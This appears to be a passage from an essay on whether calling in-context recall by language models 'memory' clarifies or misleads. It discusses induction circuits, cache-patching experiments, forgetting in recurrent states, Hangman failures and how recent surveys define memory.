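A model can produce "Brandt" after "Ilse" in at least three ways. An ordinary induction circuit uses a key that records the preceding token, a position-based circuit finds the first "Ilse" and moves forward one token, and a recurrent model reads the name from its state. "The model retained the name and used it" is true of all three, while a detailed description of how one of them looks up the name is false of the others. But "in-context recall" also covers all three, so calling the behavior memory explains more only if the term adds something about how the model encoded or stored the name.

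Calling in-context recall "memory" can mislead when the word implies more than a description of the lookup. In the position-based circuit, the model works out that "Brandt" follows "Ilse" only when the second "Ilse" arrives. It doesn't learn this when it processes the letter and then remember it, as the word "memory" might suggest.

For anyone who wants to stop the copying, the lookup description is also more useful, because it identifies which heads to disable. The memory description does better when researchers want to find out what the stored vectors represent. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, who call the cached keys and values a "key-value memory", tested 11 models on short descriptions of family trees and other relationships. In one experiment, they used two texts:

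- "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol."
- "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona."

The researchers replaced the vectors at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve" in the other text, then asked the model about Eve's family. If the vectors at a name store a fact about that person, the replacement should carry over the fact that Eve's mother is Daisy. If they instead give the name a role that doesn't depend on which name it is, Eve should take Beth's place in the first family, and her mother should be Alice.

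The models treated Alice as Eve's mother. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, even though the vectors for the second "Beth" were still in place. Qin and colleagues conclude that the model represents the family's structure separately from the names and then combines the two. The same pattern appeared in every type of task that the model could do. The researchers also report that changing a small set of key-value pairs implanted "false memories", which changed the models' answers in predictable ways.

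These experiments show that a description above the level of individual vectors is useful. Looking at a list of numbers wouldn't have led anyone to either hypothesis, and the two made different predictions about a text the model had never received. But the hypotheses depend mostly on the idea that stored vectors represent names and roles, and someone who avoided the word "memory" could have designed the same experiment. The term "false memory" also suggests more than the results support, since a person with a false memory is typically convinced that the event happened, while Qin and colleagues measured only the probabilities of different answers.

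### Forgetting in a fixed-size state

The memory description applies most broadly when a model's storage is limited. Jelassi and colleagues' limit on copying follows from the number of different states a model can be in. The limit doesn't depend on keys, matrices or gates, so it applies to an LSTM, to Mamba and to any future design with a fixed-size state. Someone who understood only Mamba's update rule would miss that no other update rule could avoid the limit.

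We can also predict new behaviour by considering what a recurrent model's state has to retain. For example, we can predict that recurrent models do better when they receive the question before the text, as Jelassi and colleagues found. This prediction requires memory only in the minimal sense that a state retains some information and loses the rest.

"Forgetting" is less helpful because it covers several processes that need different remedies:

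| How the state lost the name | What the loss depends on | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A gate shrank the whole state | How many tokens came after the name, and how strongly the gate acted on them | A gate that stays closer to 1 |
| The model added other values | How similar their keys were | More distinct keys or a larger state |
| The delta rule overwrote the value | Whether a later key resembled the first one | Weaker writes or more distinct keys |

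Psychology distinguishes forgetting by decay from forgetting by interference, which can suggest experiments such as Janik's comparison of filler with competing facts. Researchers can use this distinction to choose what to vary when they don't know how a trained model loses information. If they know the update rule and the size of each gate, the equation gives a more exact answer, including the share of an entry left after any number of tokens.

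Calling it memory can also lead people to infer wrongly that information a transformer fails to recall is gone. Chattaraj and Raj, for example, suggest that new information overwrites values that are in fact still in the cache. This inference is unsafe even for people. Gershman and colleagues argue that there is no decisive evidence that the brain ever permanently loses stored information, and that retrieval is the main limit on human memory.

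### Failing at Hangman

Saying that a model forgot its secret word when it changes the word halfway through a game of Hangman implies that it had chosen one and then lost it. Gemini 3 did choose GALAXY in its hidden reasoning, but it probably had nowhere to look the word up a turn later. When a model claims to have thought of a number for a guessing game, there is often no reason to believe that it ever chose one.

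A developer who diagnoses poor memory may also choose the wrong repair, such as one of the existing memory systems that helped little in Baldelli and colleagues' Hangman tests. Describing the lookup is more useful because it leads the developer to check whether the model's input contains the secret word. If it doesn't, the repair is to keep the hidden reasoning in the input or add a private note.

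The memory description can be just as useful if it specifies what information has to be kept, where and for how long. For example, "The system doesn't retain private choices between turns" correctly predicts trouble with Hangman, secret illnesses and imagined numbers, and it suggests a private note as a fix. It also doesn't wrongly imply that a model with this problem will have trouble recalling what is in its text.

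Neither description settles whether the model could have worked out the same word again at every turn, or whether its cached states held a usable trace of the word. Even if a probe could read the word from those states, Millière and Buckner would caution against concluding that the model uses it. They imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond and reconstructing the word from the ripples. The ripples contain the information, but nothing in the pond uses it.

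### How current surveys limit the word

Researchers who write about model design haven't given up on "memory", but they increasingly say what they mean by it. Zhoubian and colleagues, writing in July 2026, complain that people often use the word ambiguously for very different mechanisms. They leave out notes in external files and ordinary trained weights, and sort what remains by three questions:

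- Does it have its own controls for reading and writing (*explicit*), or is it a by-product of the model's normal computation (*implicit*)?
- Does it change only in training, or also while the model is in use?
- Is it short-term or long-term?

The survey classes the key-value cache as implicit because the architecture fixes how the model reads and extends it, and describes the cache as a temporary state of the computation. It also classes recurrent states as implicit, but it calls the cache short-term and most recurrent states long-term.

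That last distinction could mislead readers who know the terms from psychology. Zhoubian and colleagues define persistence by how far back information in a text can be and still influence the model, given practical limits on storage. By this standard, a recurrent state counts as long-term memory even if it has lost the plumber's name, while a cache that holds the name exactly counts as short-term. Their labels are useful for comparing designs, but not for predicting which model will recall the name.

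Other surveys categorize memory differently. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a September survey of 59 model releases, discusses both the growing cache and the fixed-size state as "model-internal contextual memory". It contrasts recurrent states with "explicit-memory" methods, which seem to include the caches that Zhoubian and colleagues call implicit. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an October survey, puts the cache under "parametric memory", a term Anthropic's tutorial uses for knowledge in the weights.

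Han and colleagues set the clearest limits on comparing model memory with human memory. They use psychological terms only as design vocabulary and say they are not evidence that the two kinds of memory are equivalent. For each term, they list a risk of taking the analogy too far. They warn, for example, that a retrieved "episode" is an engineered record rather than a human recollection, and that compressing or deleting entries is a policy choice rather than the equivalent of what a brain does during sleep. They treat the cache as working memory by default, and as long-term memory only if the software stores it and reuses it in a later session.

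Their vocabulary also raises a practical question about methods that delete parts of the cache to save space. Developers usually judge these methods by speed and by how well the model still predicts text. Han and colleagues want developers to also check which entries a method silently discards and whether the model needed them later. This check is needed whether or not the cache resembles human memory.

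Millière and Buckner see the same difficulty with psychological terms in general. They cite Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina, who in 2019 urged researchers to apply such terms to artificial intelligence with care. They note that authors use words like "reasoning" and "understanding" in different ways and so risk misunderstanding one another. They recommend clarifying the term first and then testing for the ability, with controlled experiments on behaviour and interventions on the model's internal states. Someone who claims that a model "remembers the plumber" would then have to specify whether they mean that the name affects the answer, that a saved state carries it between turns, or that the model has some experience of recalling it. Researchers can test the first by changing the name in the letter and the second by deleting the letter and keeping the state, but they have no comparable test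 for the third.
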